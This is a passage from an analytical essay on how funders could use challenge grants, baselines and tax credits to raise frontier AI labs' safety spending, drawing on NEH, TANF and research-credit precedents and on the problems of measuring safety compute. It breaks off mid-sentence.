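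Other winners did find new backers. The Gates Foundation paid the whole $729,000 match for a Los Angeles charity that helps children in foster care, after seeing it among the finalists. KIPP, a network of charter schools, used the search for a match to approach funders it hadn't worked with before. Its spokesman thought the deadline helped because it "pushes foundations to make decisions".

The rush also produced a bad pledge. School districts couldn't use their own money for the match, and Beaverton, Oregon, needed $800,000 for an arts programme. A businessman who planned to sell advertisements on the back of grocery receipts pledged half of it. His advertising business never got going, and he paid $25,000 but missed the next instalment of $50,000, two years after the district had counted the full $400,000 towards its match. For the 2011 round, the department cut the required match to between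 5% and 15%, depending on the type of grant, and announced the winners in December, a better time of year for foundations.

Donors can also relabel money they have already promised as matching funds. When the publisher Walter Annenberg offered $25 million for new public schools in New York, the recipients had to raise two dollars for each of his. *Using Challenge Grants Has Fans And Detractors* (Sommerfeld, 1994) quotes a Citibank executive who expected part of the bank's 1990 commitment to the city's schools to count toward the match. Joan Lipsitz of the Lilly Endowment, a large foundation, said that if no new money was available, the challenge would at least give funders a chance to reconsider how they spent what they already gave.

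### When conditional grants meet each other

When several funders are each waiting for the others, one can end the deadlock by paying first. Angel Braestrup, who runs a small family foundation, wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly about a grantee that couldn't collect more than $120,000 in approved grants until it found $20,000 in cash, which her foundation provided. The foundation normally pays first and gives the recipient a year to raise at least as much from others. In 15 years and nearly 1,000 grants, fewer than ten recipients failed to raise the match. That is a good record for paying early, but many of the recipients may have been able to raise the money without a condition.

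Funders can also break the deadlock by counting one another's grants, which NEH calls "mirror matching". Under NEH's 2018 rules, its grant and a private foundation's challenge grant could each count towards the match the other required, provided the recipient documented that the foundation allowed this.

Mirror matching reduces the amount other donors have to give. Suppose NEH and a foundation each offer a museum $300,000 at 3:1, and the same outside gifts can count towards both conditions. The museum would normally need $900,000 from other donors, but if each funder counts the other's $300,000 towards the match, it needs only $600,000. Both funders can then report a 3:1 match, although other donors have given only one dollar for each dollar of conditional money. At 1:1, the two grants would satisfy each other's conditions, and the museum would need no other donors.

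### From donors to a lab

The unconditional gift in Munich probably worked by reassuring opera-goers about a project they knew little about. A frontier lab knows more about its own safety research than any funder does, so there is less reason to expect an unconditional grant to draw out more of the lab's own money. A lab also might not be as indifferent to the match ratio as people giving $45 by post, because its finance staff would work out what each offer was worth. Even so, the offer might still not be enough to change the lab's budget.

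The GlobalGiving result is even harder to apply to AI labs, because those donors had to guess what thousands of strangers would do, while a lab decides for itself whether it meets the condition. A lab can also turn down any offer that would require it to spend more on safety than it already planned to.

The arithmetic of matching donations also applies to labs. A lab might plan to spend $40 million on safety next year and accept a $10 million grant on the condition that it does. If it spends the grant on safety as well, the total rises to $50 million, but the lab's own contribution hasn't changed. A 1:1 match has the same result when every donor gives what they would have given anyway. There are too few frontier labs for a funder to offer the grant to some at random and compare them with the rest, so it would need another way to estimate what the lab would have spent without the grant.

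Stacked grants would be a problem here too. Two funders could each promise $10 million on the condition that a lab spend the same $40 million it already planned to spend, and the lab would collect $20 million without adding any money of its own. If each funder also counted the other's grant toward the $40 million, the lab could meet both conditions with $30 million of its own money, $10 million less than it had planned. A funder could prevent this by requiring the lab to disclose all other conditional grants and by not counting money from them.

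## Counting a lab's own spending in place of outside donations

A lab's own spending, unlike an outside donation, doesn't show that anyone else thought the work was worth funding, and no donor or bank can confirm what the money was for. The lab's payroll records can prove that it paid an engineer $500,000, but not that she spent the year on safety.

A lab can also report more safety spending without spending more. Suppose its team for blocking spam accounts costs $30 million a year and has always been in the product budget. If the lab moves the team into the safety budget, its reported safety spending rises by $30 million, even though everyone keeps doing the same job. NEH's old ban on internal funds prevented this problem in its challenge grants, but a scheme for labs can't use the same ban.

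The closest precedents are therefore rules about an organisation's own spending. A maintenance-of-effort rule requires a grant recipient to keep its own spending at or above a past level. A tax credit for increased research cuts a company's tax bill when it spends more on research than some baseline. Both aim at additionality, the extent to which the grant or tax credit causes spending that would not otherwise have happened.

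### Three payment rules

Let S be the lab's own safety spending in a year, excluding anything the funder pays. The funder could pay a share m of all of S, a share m of the part above a baseline B, or a fixed sum G once S reaches a threshold T. Here m is the grant paid per dollar of spending, so an m of 0.25 equals a match ratio of 4:1.

In this example, a lab spends $100 million a year on safety and a funder wants it to spend $130 million. The table uses a share of 25%, a baseline of $100 million and a fixed sum of $15 million.

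| Rule | Payment | If the lab stays at $100 million | If it rises to $130 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all spending | mS | $25 million | $32.5 million |
| Share above a baseline | m × max(0, S − B) | nothing | $7.5 million |
| Fixed sum at a threshold | G if S ≥ T, otherwise 0 | nothing | $15 million |

The first two rules give the lab the same incentive, since each extra dollar the lab spends brings in 25 cents under both. The baseline saves the funder $25 million that it would otherwise pay for work already under way.

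The lab's decision depends on how much it values the extra safety research, which might make its products more reliable or prevent an embarrassing failure. If the lab values each extra safety dollar at 60 cents, the additional $30 million is worth $18 million to it, so the increase costs it a net $12 million. A fixed sum of $15 million would leave it $3 million better off, so it should agree. It would turn down $10 million. It would also turn down the 25% share above the baseline, because each extra dollar would return only 85 cents.

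The $15 million grant buys no extra safety spending if the lab had already planned to spend $130 million, and $10 million extra if it had planned to spend $120 million. In either case, an accountant checking the books afterwards would find a genuine $130 million in safety spending.

A low offer can make this worse. The lab that needed $12 million will reject $10 million, but the lab that had planned the spending anyway will accept it, so the funder will pay only for spending that would have happened without the grant.

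The flat 60 cents is a simplification. A lab that freely chose to spend $100 million probably valued its last dollar at about a dollar and would value each further dollar less. Suppose the value falls steadily from a dollar to 20 cents over the next $30 million. The average is still 60 cents and the net cost is still $12 million, but the 25% share now has some effect. The lab keeps adding money until the next dollar is worth 75 cents to it, at about $109.4 million, and the funder pays about $2.3 million.

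A funder paying a share of spending above the baseline would have to pay 80 cents per extra dollar, or $24 million, to raise the lab's spending to $130 million. A fixed sum slightly above $12 million would achieve the same increase, because the funder would no longer pay the high rate on the first extra dollars, which the lab needed little persuasion to spend. But a funder who guesses too low and offers $11 million would get no increase.

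The funder can measure S, but the baseline is an estimate of what S would have been without the grant. If the baseline is too low, the funder pays for spending the lab had already planned. If it is too high, the lab has to spend a lot before it earns anything and may not try.

### How US states met a spending rule with charities' money

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) is a federal programme that gives US states $16.5 billion a year to help low-income families. To receive its full grant, a state must spend at least 80% of what it spent on the earlier welfare programmes in 1994, or 75% if it meets a target for getting recipients into work activities. It loses a dollar of the next year's grant for each dollar it falls short. The next year's grant is therefore F − max(0, B − S), where F is the full grant, B is the required spending and S is what the state spent.

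This penalty protects existing spending but doesn't reward an increase. Under the same rule, a funder could give the example lab $30 million for safety and deduct a dollar for every dollar the lab cut from its own $100 million. Total spending would reach $130 million, but the funder would pay for the whole $30 million increase, whereas a well-judged threshold grant would cost about $12 million.

In 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told states that they could count spending by charities and other private groups toward the requirement. The services had to fit TANF's purposes and reach eligible families, and the charity had to agree. If a food bank that had fed poor families for decades signed an agreement, the state could count the food as its own effort.

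The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed every state about counting private spending. Three states did so in fiscal year 2007, 24 in 2010 and 13 in 2011, according to GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2012). The peak coincided with a recession fund that paid states whose caseloads or spending had risen. In 2011 private groups supplied 49.4% of Utah's counted spending and 46.4% of Georgia's.

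By 2015 the number of states was back up to 16, according to a second GAO survey, *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2016). Georgia's share had reached nearly 60%. Twelve of the 16 states counted food assistance. Ohio estimated the value of the food that one food bank gave to eligible families, and New Hampshire counted after-school activities at a YMCA and a Boys and Girls Club.

These figures alone don't prove that states cut their own spending, since a state could count a food bank and keep its budget unchanged. But one state official told GAO that the practice was a "budgetary strategy to save state dollars". That state had reduced its own spending on TANF-related services and counted existing charities to make up the difference. *Georgia's Abuse of TANF Provision Gets Congressional Attention*, from the think tank Georgia Budget and Policy Institute, accused the state of eliminating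 subsidised jobs and work supports while counting private services that already existed.

The reason states gave most often for counting charities' spending was to develop partnerships with private groups. But officials in all three states that GAO interviewed said these partnerships had existed before the state began counting that spending.

GAO also asked what states would do if they could no longer count contributions from charities. Of the 25 that thought they might have to act, eight said they were very or extremely likely to look for existing state spending that they hadn't counted before to use instead. Five said the same about cutting services in another area.

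The most recent evidence comes from GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2024), released in January 2025. Two of the eight states it examined had counted private spending in fiscal year 2023. Ohio met 8.8% of its requirement through its association of food banks. New Mexico met 15% by asking organisations across the state to list any programmes that fitted TANF's purposes, the non-federal money they spent on them and their volunteers' hours. GAO chose the eight states for variety, so the result can't show whether the practice has become less common nationally.

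*Strengthening Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) as a Safety Net* (2023), a rule proposed by the Administration for Children and Families, the HHS agency that runs TANF, would have stopped states from counting private donations and services toward their required spending. States could still have counted spending by state and local government. The agency gave the example of a state with a $100 million requirement that counts $25 million from food banks and then cuts its own contribution to $75 million. It couldn't work out how much of this was happening, because states don't report where their counted spending comes from.

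The change was one of seven in the proposal, and others drew more political attention. One of those would probably have barred states from using TANF money for some centres that counsel women who are already pregnant. HHS received more than 7,000 comments and withdrew the whole proposal in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, so states can still count charities' spending. HHS explained in its withdrawal notice (2025) that it wanted more public input on allowable spending but no longer had time to gather it. Republicans on the House Ways and Means Committee welcomed the decision in *Following House Passage of Legislation to Reverse Biden Administration's Targeting of Pregnancy* (2025) and argued that HHS had never had the authority to make the rule.

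A lab would have similar opportunities. Universities study its models, government institutes test them, and a cloud company might donate computing time for safety research. If the lab could count the value of all this, it could reach $130 million while cutting its own budget. A funder could avoid that by counting only what the lab pays, minus anything others reimburse. The funder would still have to deal with the response that eight states predicted, which was to search the existing budget for something else to count.

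### A proposed tax credit for AI safety research

In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a tax credit that is close to a challenge grant for labs. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), ARI wanted Republicans to add it to that year's budget reconciliation bill, at a time when the party had almost no interest in new rules on AI companies.

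Americans for Responsible Innovation's two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a tax credit of 25% of qualifying investments in eight areas of research, including alignment, security, bias and data privacy. A company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings, with redactions where security required them, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

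ARI left open whether the 25% credit applies to all of a company's qualifying spending or only to the increase. For a lab that raises its qualifying spending from $100 million to $130 million, the credit would be $32.5 million on the first reading and $7.5 million on the second.

ARI's Iskandar Haykel used the first reading in *AI Security Tax Incentives*. In his example, a developer called Matrix has $40 million of qualifying investments and gets 25% of the full amount, or $10 million. He also wrote that requiring labs to spend more than in the previous year would keep the credit from subsidising existing investments. But under his calculation, a lab that raised its spending from $100 million to $100 million and one dollar would qualify for a $25 million credit, nearly all of it for spending it was already doing.

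The example lab gets 60 cents of value from each extra dollar it spends on safety. Raising its spending from last year's $100 million to $130 million would bring in $32.5 million at a net cost of $12 million, for a gain of $20.5 million. Raising it by one dollar would bring in $25 million at almost no cost, so the lab does better by adding only the dollar. If the credit applied only to the increase, the lab would stay at $100 million and the government would pay nothing. Neither version produces the extra $30 million of safety spending, but crediting the full amount costs the government $25 million.

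Haykel also described the $10 million as the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, but an exemption is worth less than a credit. A $10 million credit cuts a tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21% federal corporate tax cuts it by $2.1 million. Depending on how Congress settled both questions, a lab that raised its spending to $130 million could save between about $1.6 million and $32.5 million. A lab with no taxable profit would save nothing that year unless the government paid the credit in cash or let the lab sell it, options Haykel mentioned in a footnote.

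The reconciliation bill became law on July 4, 2025 without ARI's credit. It did let companies fully deduct domestic research costs in the year they occur, as reported in APS News' *Congress passes reconciliation bill, with impacts for R&D* (2025). That deduction is the same for research that makes models safer and research that makes them more powerful, so it gives a lab no reason to move money from one to the other.

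Two law professors, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, have since made a separate proposal in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They argue for a credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. Neither their credit nor ARI's appears to have become a bill in Congress.

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, answers the objection that rich labs don't need the money. He compares the safety credit to the one that the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave to companies developing treatments for rare diseases. He argues that drug companies could already afford that research, and that the credit changed where they spent their next dollar. A safety credit could similarly affect which team a research director gives the next engineers or chips.

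This is a good argument for paying on a lab's additional safety spending, but not on the rest. Hundreds of orphan drugs won approval in the decades after the Orphan Drug Act, but it is unclear how much the tax credit contributed. The act also gave the drugs' makers seven years of market exclusivity, which may have mattered more.

Arbel accepts that safety work is hard to tell from capability work, and proposes attestation and audits. He thinks labs would be unlikely to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, since they already have every incentive to fund that research and would risk their reputations. He may be right, but a lab could still truthfully claim credit for safety work it had already planned, without any such scheme.

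### When this year's spending becomes next year's baseline

ARI's requirement that a lab beat its previous year's spending also weakens the incentive, even if the credit covers only the increase. An extra dollar of safety spending this year earns the lab 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar. If the lab is still above the baseline next year, its credit will then be 25 cents smaller. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the lab gains only about 2.3 cents from the extra dollar.

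The extra dollar is worth m − m/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate. If m is 0.25 and r is 0.10, that is 0.023, so a credit that appears to cut the cost of safety research by 25% actually cuts it by just over 2%.

A permanent increase is no better for the lab. If the example lab raises its spending by $30 million, to $130 million, and keeps it there, it collects $7.5 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. Because it gets 60 cents of value from each extra dollar, the increase costs it a net $12 million a year, so the payment doesn't cover the first year's cost.

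The lab could do much better by bunching its spending. If it alternated between $130 million and $70 million a year, it would still average $100 million, but it would collect 25% of a $60 million increase, or $15 million, every second year. It could shift some spending between years by changing when it buys computing time or pays outside testers.

If the credit is instead read as covering all spending, a lab that raised its spending by one dollar each year would collect about $25 million every year. A lab that jumped to $130 million would have to spend more than that the following year or lose the entire credit, so it would have good reason not to jump.

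Threshold grants can have the same problem when a funder renews them. If a lab reaches $130 million and the funder then asks for another 30%, the next target is $169 million. A lab that expects this will be reluctant to meet the first target. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

### Fixed, averaged and industry-wide baselines

A fixed baseline avoids the ratchet. If B stays at $100 million, every dollar above it earns the full 25 cents each year, whatever the lab spent the year before. But a fixed figure goes out of date. If a lab's safety budget would have grown by 30% a year anyway, it would reach about $220 million after three years, and the funder would owe the lab $30 million that year for growth the funder didn't cause.

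TANF's baseline went out of date in the other direction. Congress set it in 1994 dollars with no adjustment for inflation. The Administration for Children and Families estimates that by 2023, states had to spend only about half as much in real terms as they had spent in 1994. Congress did update another TANF reference year, which is used to calculate how much credit a state gets for a falling caseload. The agency's *Work Participation Rate Calculation Changes* would update the regulations to match, changing the year from 2005 to 2015.

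The base year should be over before the lab hears about the scheme. If a funder announces that next year will set the baseline for the five years after it, each dollar the lab cuts or postpones next year adds 25 cents to each of the five later payments. Those payments are worth about 95 cents at the same 10% discount rate, so the lab could gain nearly a dollar on top of each dollar of safety spending it saves.

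A recipient can revise its spending figure even for a finished year by changing what the figure includes. GAO's *Recovery Act* (2009) examined eight US stimulus programmes, worth about $100.5 billion, with rules meant to stop recipients from replacing their own money with federal money. For the education fund, Congress told states to maintain at least their 2006 level of support. The Department of Education gave states some freedom in defining that level, and some states planned to lower their 2006 figures by billions of dollars. The department didn't require them to explain why, so GAO recommended that it do so.

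Another stimulus programme required applicants for broadband grants to show that they would not have carried out the project during the grant period without federal help. This is the right question for testing additionality, but a lab would have to answer it from its own plans, which it could write with the grant in mind.

The baseline could instead be an average of several past years. If it were the average of the previous three, an extra dollar of spending would raise it by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. The lab would lose the same 25 cents, but more slowly, and the delay would be worth about 4.3 cents to it. Averaging would also reduce the gain from alternating between spending $130 million and $70 million, from $15 million every second year to $10 million.

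The existing US credit for research is a compromise. It pays up to 20% of qualifying costs above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method, according to *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, a legal summary. Under the simplified method, the base is half the average of the previous three years, so an extra dollar of spending reduces later claims by less. By the same arithmetic as before, the credit on that dollar is worth about 8.2 cents out of the nominal 14. But the government also pays for a good deal of existing work. A company that spent a steady $100 million a year would collect $7 million a year without increasing its research.

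An industry-wide baseline depends on what other labs spend on safety. Suppose the example lab has total costs of $5 billion and the other frontier labs spend an average of 2.4% of theirs on safety. Its baseline would be $120 million. The lab's own spending wouldn't raise the baseline, so it would keep the full 25 cents on each dollar it spent above that amount. The baseline would still rise if safety budgets were growing everywhere.

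But the example lab would have to add $20 million before it earned anything, and raising its spending to $130 million would earn it only $2.5 million. A lab of the same size that already spent $150 million would collect $7.5 million without changing anything. There are also so few frontier labs that each would affect the others' baselines. With five labs of equal size, an extra dollar from one would raise every rival's baseline by 25 cents, and labs that understood this might prefer that none of them raised spending first. The funder would also need comparable figures from labs that had not signed up for the grant.

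The table compares these baselines for a 25% share. The value of an extra dollar assumes a 10% discount rate and a lab that stays above its baseline.

| Baseline | Value to the lab of one extra dollar | Yearly payment for a steady $100 million | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 cents | $25 million | Pays mostly for existing work |
| Fixed at $100 million | 25 cents | nothing | Goes out of date |
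| Last year's spending | 2.3 cents | nothing | Penalises next year's claim |
| Average of last three years | 4.3 cents | nothing | Penalises the next three claims |
| Half of that average | 14.6 cents | $12.5 million | Pays for half of existing work |
| Other labs' average share | 25 cents | Depends on the other labs | Needs rivals' figures; can reward a lab that is already ahead |

For a grant that lasts only a few years, the fixed baseline looks best, with its growth written into the contract. The funder might start from the lab's safety spending in a completed year, say $100 million, and raise the baseline by 15% a year, to $115 million and then about $132 million. The lab can't change those figures, so it keeps the full reward for each dollar it spends above them. The 15% would be a guess at how fast the lab's spending would have grown without the grant, and the funder would lose money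 if it was too low.

The contract would also need to define safety spending the same way for the baseline and the current year. If the lab later moves its $30 million spam team into the safety budget, the funder can add the team's base-year cost to the baseline, which removes the apparent increase.

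## Measuring what a lab spends on safety

Company accounts are a poor source of data on safety spending because they sort costs by what the company bought, not why. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs, but not how much went to safety. A funder would have to build its own measure, starting from the little that labs make public.

### What labs disclose

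Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has broken down the costs of three AI developers. Using press reports, it estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026, so Epoch AI could separate out their staff costs. The breakdown doesn't list safety spending separately for any of the three. A safety researcher's salary would be counted under staff, and the computing for her experiments under research and development.

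Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its share offering, gives the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is legally required to balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty doesn't set a safety budget, because directors could strike that balance at many levels of spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the document, the commentator Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company selling shares has some reason to do so, since investors may prefer it to spend the money on growth.

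The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous capabilities and how they protect whistleblowers. None of the indicators measures how much money, staff or computing a company devotes to safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and the institute found no evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a meaningful safety team. A funder might reject a lab because of such a finding, but it couldn't use the grades to calculate a payment.

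The most useful public number is the share of a lab's computing that goes to safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed several figures that would help outsiders follow AI development. Safety research took about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

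Anthropic called this a conservative estimate. The figure excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the computing used by safety classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and models' answers. Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the percentage is a poor guide to the total effort. A single week may also be unrepresentative. If a lab started a large training run the next week, safety's share would fall even if the lab had cut no safety work.

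News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work. A grant contract that set a percentage without specifying the total could cause the same confusion.

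Other published percentages are much less reliable. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a web page of industry estimates, puts safety at 5–8% of Anthropic's costs, or $400–700 million a year. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts safety at 15–25% of research and development spending, or $100–200 million. Neither gives a calculation alongside its figure. The wiki's numbers imply a research budget of roughly $700–800 million, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research computing alone in 2025.

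Multiplying Anthropic's 6% by Epoch AI's $4.1 billion gives about $250 million, but this estimate applies a percentage from one week of 2026 to all of 2025 and leaves out salaries.

### An estimate from published research

Someone without access to a lab's accounts can still count its publications. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He gave the titles to Gemini, Google's AI model, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a title as safety if its safety probability was above 50%, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety titles over time.

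OpenAI's share was rising, and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, though much of Google DeepMind's output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's share had clearly fallen. This surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its work around 2023. He acknowledged that the fall might only mean Anthropic's product teams had started publishing more. The companies' margins of error also overlapped, or nearly did.

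Readers of a forum cross-post of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* found more serious problems. One pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had missed. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect how it divides its work on language models. The same reader objected that labs rarely publish research that makes frontier models more capable, so the public record omits most of the work that safety research should be compared with.

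Selective publication could greatly overstate safety's share of a lab's work. Suppose a lab runs 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes all of the safety projects but only 20 of the capability ones. Half of its papers would be about safety, but only a fifth of its projects. When Finke asked whether better filtering of public papers would help, the reader replied that an answer would need data from inside the labs. A grant tied to publications would make the problem worse, because a lab could raise its share of safety papers by holding back capability papers or splitting one safety paper into two.

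### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That wording allows for much less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing, which is how many people remember the pledge.

"To date" limits the promise to computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, just before a major expansion. "Secured" could cover only chips already running or also chips on order. The sentence also doesn't specify how OpenAI would spread the computing over the four years.

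Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year and then doubled its capacity annually. A team that received 20 units every year would have 20% of the company's computing in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. If the 20 units were the total for all four years, the team would get five a year, and its share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. His sources, about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, also said it was never clear how the company would calculate the 20%. Leike's public complaint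 makes their account more credible. But the promise had three years left to run and set no yearly amounts, so nobody could have proved in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken it.

A vague promise is more of a problem for a funder than for a lab. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how a lab might divide its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. The modelled lab is simplified, but the result suggests that a lab could make a precise promise without tying its researchers to a method that later proves useless.

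The choice of denominator can still change the figure a good deal. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who work on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, propose that labs log and publish how they use their computing. In an invented example from their paper *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), research that doesn't improve capabilities gets 4% of a lab's computing, capability research 64%, and safeguard classifiers another 4%. The rest serves customers or sits idle. This lab could truthfully report that safety research gets 4% of all its computing or about 6% of its research computing. If it also counted the classifiers as safety, it could report 8% of the total.

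The gap is wider for larger promises. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs commit a quarter of their computing to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety, which is a loose analogy. But a score is a better trigger than a date if the danger grows with the model's ability. For the lab in Dean and Larsen's example, a quarter of all computing would be about six times what safety research gets now, and a quarter of research computing would be about four times.

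### Staff, computing and outside payments

A contract in dollars avoids the denominator, but the funder then has to decide how to price each kind of spending.

Staff are easiest to count when they work in a dedicated safety team. At $1 million each, 50 researchers would cost $50 million a year. But many people who contribute to safety also do other work. The US research tax credit counts all of an employee's wages if at least 80% of her work qualifies. A similar rule for safety would save paperwork, but it could count $1 million for an engineer who did $800,000 worth of safety work.

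AI labs also pay staff partly in shares. If the 50 researchers receive half their pay in shares and the share price doubles, revaluing the shares would raise the team's cost from $50 million to $75 million, although the lab hasn't hired anyone. The funder can prevent this by valuing the shares at their price on the day the lab granted them. It could also ask for the number of full-time researchers, so that a pay rise doesn't look like more research.

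Computing leaves better records. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a lab would log each research job's owner, the chips and hours it used, and its code and data. It would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. These logs could show how much computing a job used, but someone would still have to decide whether the job was safety research.

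A lab can price the same computing hours in different ways. Suppose its safety team uses 20 million H100-hours in a year. At a market rental price of $3 an hour, this costs $60 million, but if the lab owns its chips and pays $2 an hour to run and replace them, it spends only $40 million. If the lab used its own cost for the baseline year and the market price for the grant year, it could report $20 million of new spending without running any extra experiments. A funder could prevent this by writing a single price per H100-hour into the contract and applying it to both years.

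Neither price exactly measures what the lab gives up. In Gan's model, a lab can take computing for safety from its customers, who then get less service, or from its capability research, which delays new models. It may also have idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the computing is idle and 4% goes to research that doesn't improve capabilities. Running low-priority experiments on the idle chips would almost triple the share spent on such research, and the lab would give up very little, whatever the experiments were worth.

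Payments to outsiders are the easiest part to verify, because an invoice and a bank transfer involve someone other than the lab. The funder still has to decide which payments are for safety. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute it had a $2 million budget for grants to independent researchers studying AI and mental health. That research concerns harm from AI, but a funder worried about losing control of advanced systems might not want to match the grants. Free access to a model is harder to value, because access worth $1 million at the lab's list price could cost the lab far less to provide.

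A funder also has to decide whether spending by a lab's affiliated foundation counts. OpenAI said in its survey answers that its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. Part of that will pay for safety research and testing, and other parts may go to health. NEH faced a similar question with the hypothetical University X Foundation, whose money it first refused and later accepted. A funder that wants to change the company's budget should exclude the foundation's grants, because they could rise by hundreds of millions of dollars while the company spent less.

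### Work that also improves the product

Spending is hardest to classify when it pays for work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is the standard example. Researchers developed much of it to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

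Safety tests have the same problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) scored dozens of models on ordinary capability tests, giving each model a single overall score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A lab could therefore improve its results by training a larger model and describe the improvement as safety progress, which the paper calls safetywashing. Other tests did not have this problem. For instance, more capable models tended to look more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons.

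The test results in that paper are now old, but the same question now applies to budgets. Anthropic's 6% leaves out work that serves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen go further and class any computing that improves capabilities as capability research, however much it also helps safety. They designed their rule to verify a slowdown in AI development, where the dangerous mistake is to miss capability research. The rule also suits a grant, because a lab already has a commercial motive to do work that improves its product, so paying for that work is less likely to produce anything the lab wouldn't have done anyway.

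Some of the most valuable safety work may be in training that customers also like, and the exclusion could discourage it. To get more of the grant, a lab could move researchers from making its main model more honest to a separate project that counts in full but matters less. The funder could instead count only the extra cost of the safety part. If a training run cost $40 million and would have cost $34 million without its safety features, the lab could claim $6 million. This is closer to what the funder wants to pay for, but the $34 million is an estimate for a run that never happened, and only the lab can make that estimate.

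Another problem is how to count monitoring. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in extra computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At that rate, monitoring $100 million of work would cost $20 million, and doubling the work would double that cost. A lab could therefore reach a spending target just by growing, without protecting any model better. But excluding monitoring, as Anthropic's percentage excludes classifiers, ignores a real expense that a careless lab could avoid. A funder could list monitoring separately and count only increases in its cost per hour of use.

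Whichever rule the contract uses, the lab's staff will have to apply it to thousands of jobs. Dean and Larsen warn that companies may misclassify capability work even without intending to deceive anyone, because a team that gains from a label will tend to find reasons to use it. They suggest that each lab publish descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. They also think stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the auditing would be accurate enough to verify a broad slowdown but too coarse for a grant, because the error could be larger than the entire 4% in their own example.

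### One lab, two definitions

The lab in the earlier example had a baseline of $100 million and a target of $130 million. Suppose it now reports that it reached the target by spending $50 million on staff, $60 million on computing and $20 million on outside payments. The funder examines the computing and finds that $40 million of it also improved the lab's product. If the funder excludes that $40 million, the lab's safety spending is $90 million.

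This doesn't mean that spending fell by $10 million. The $100 million baseline may also include computing that improved the product, and the funder has to remove it before comparing the two years. The result depends on how much there was:

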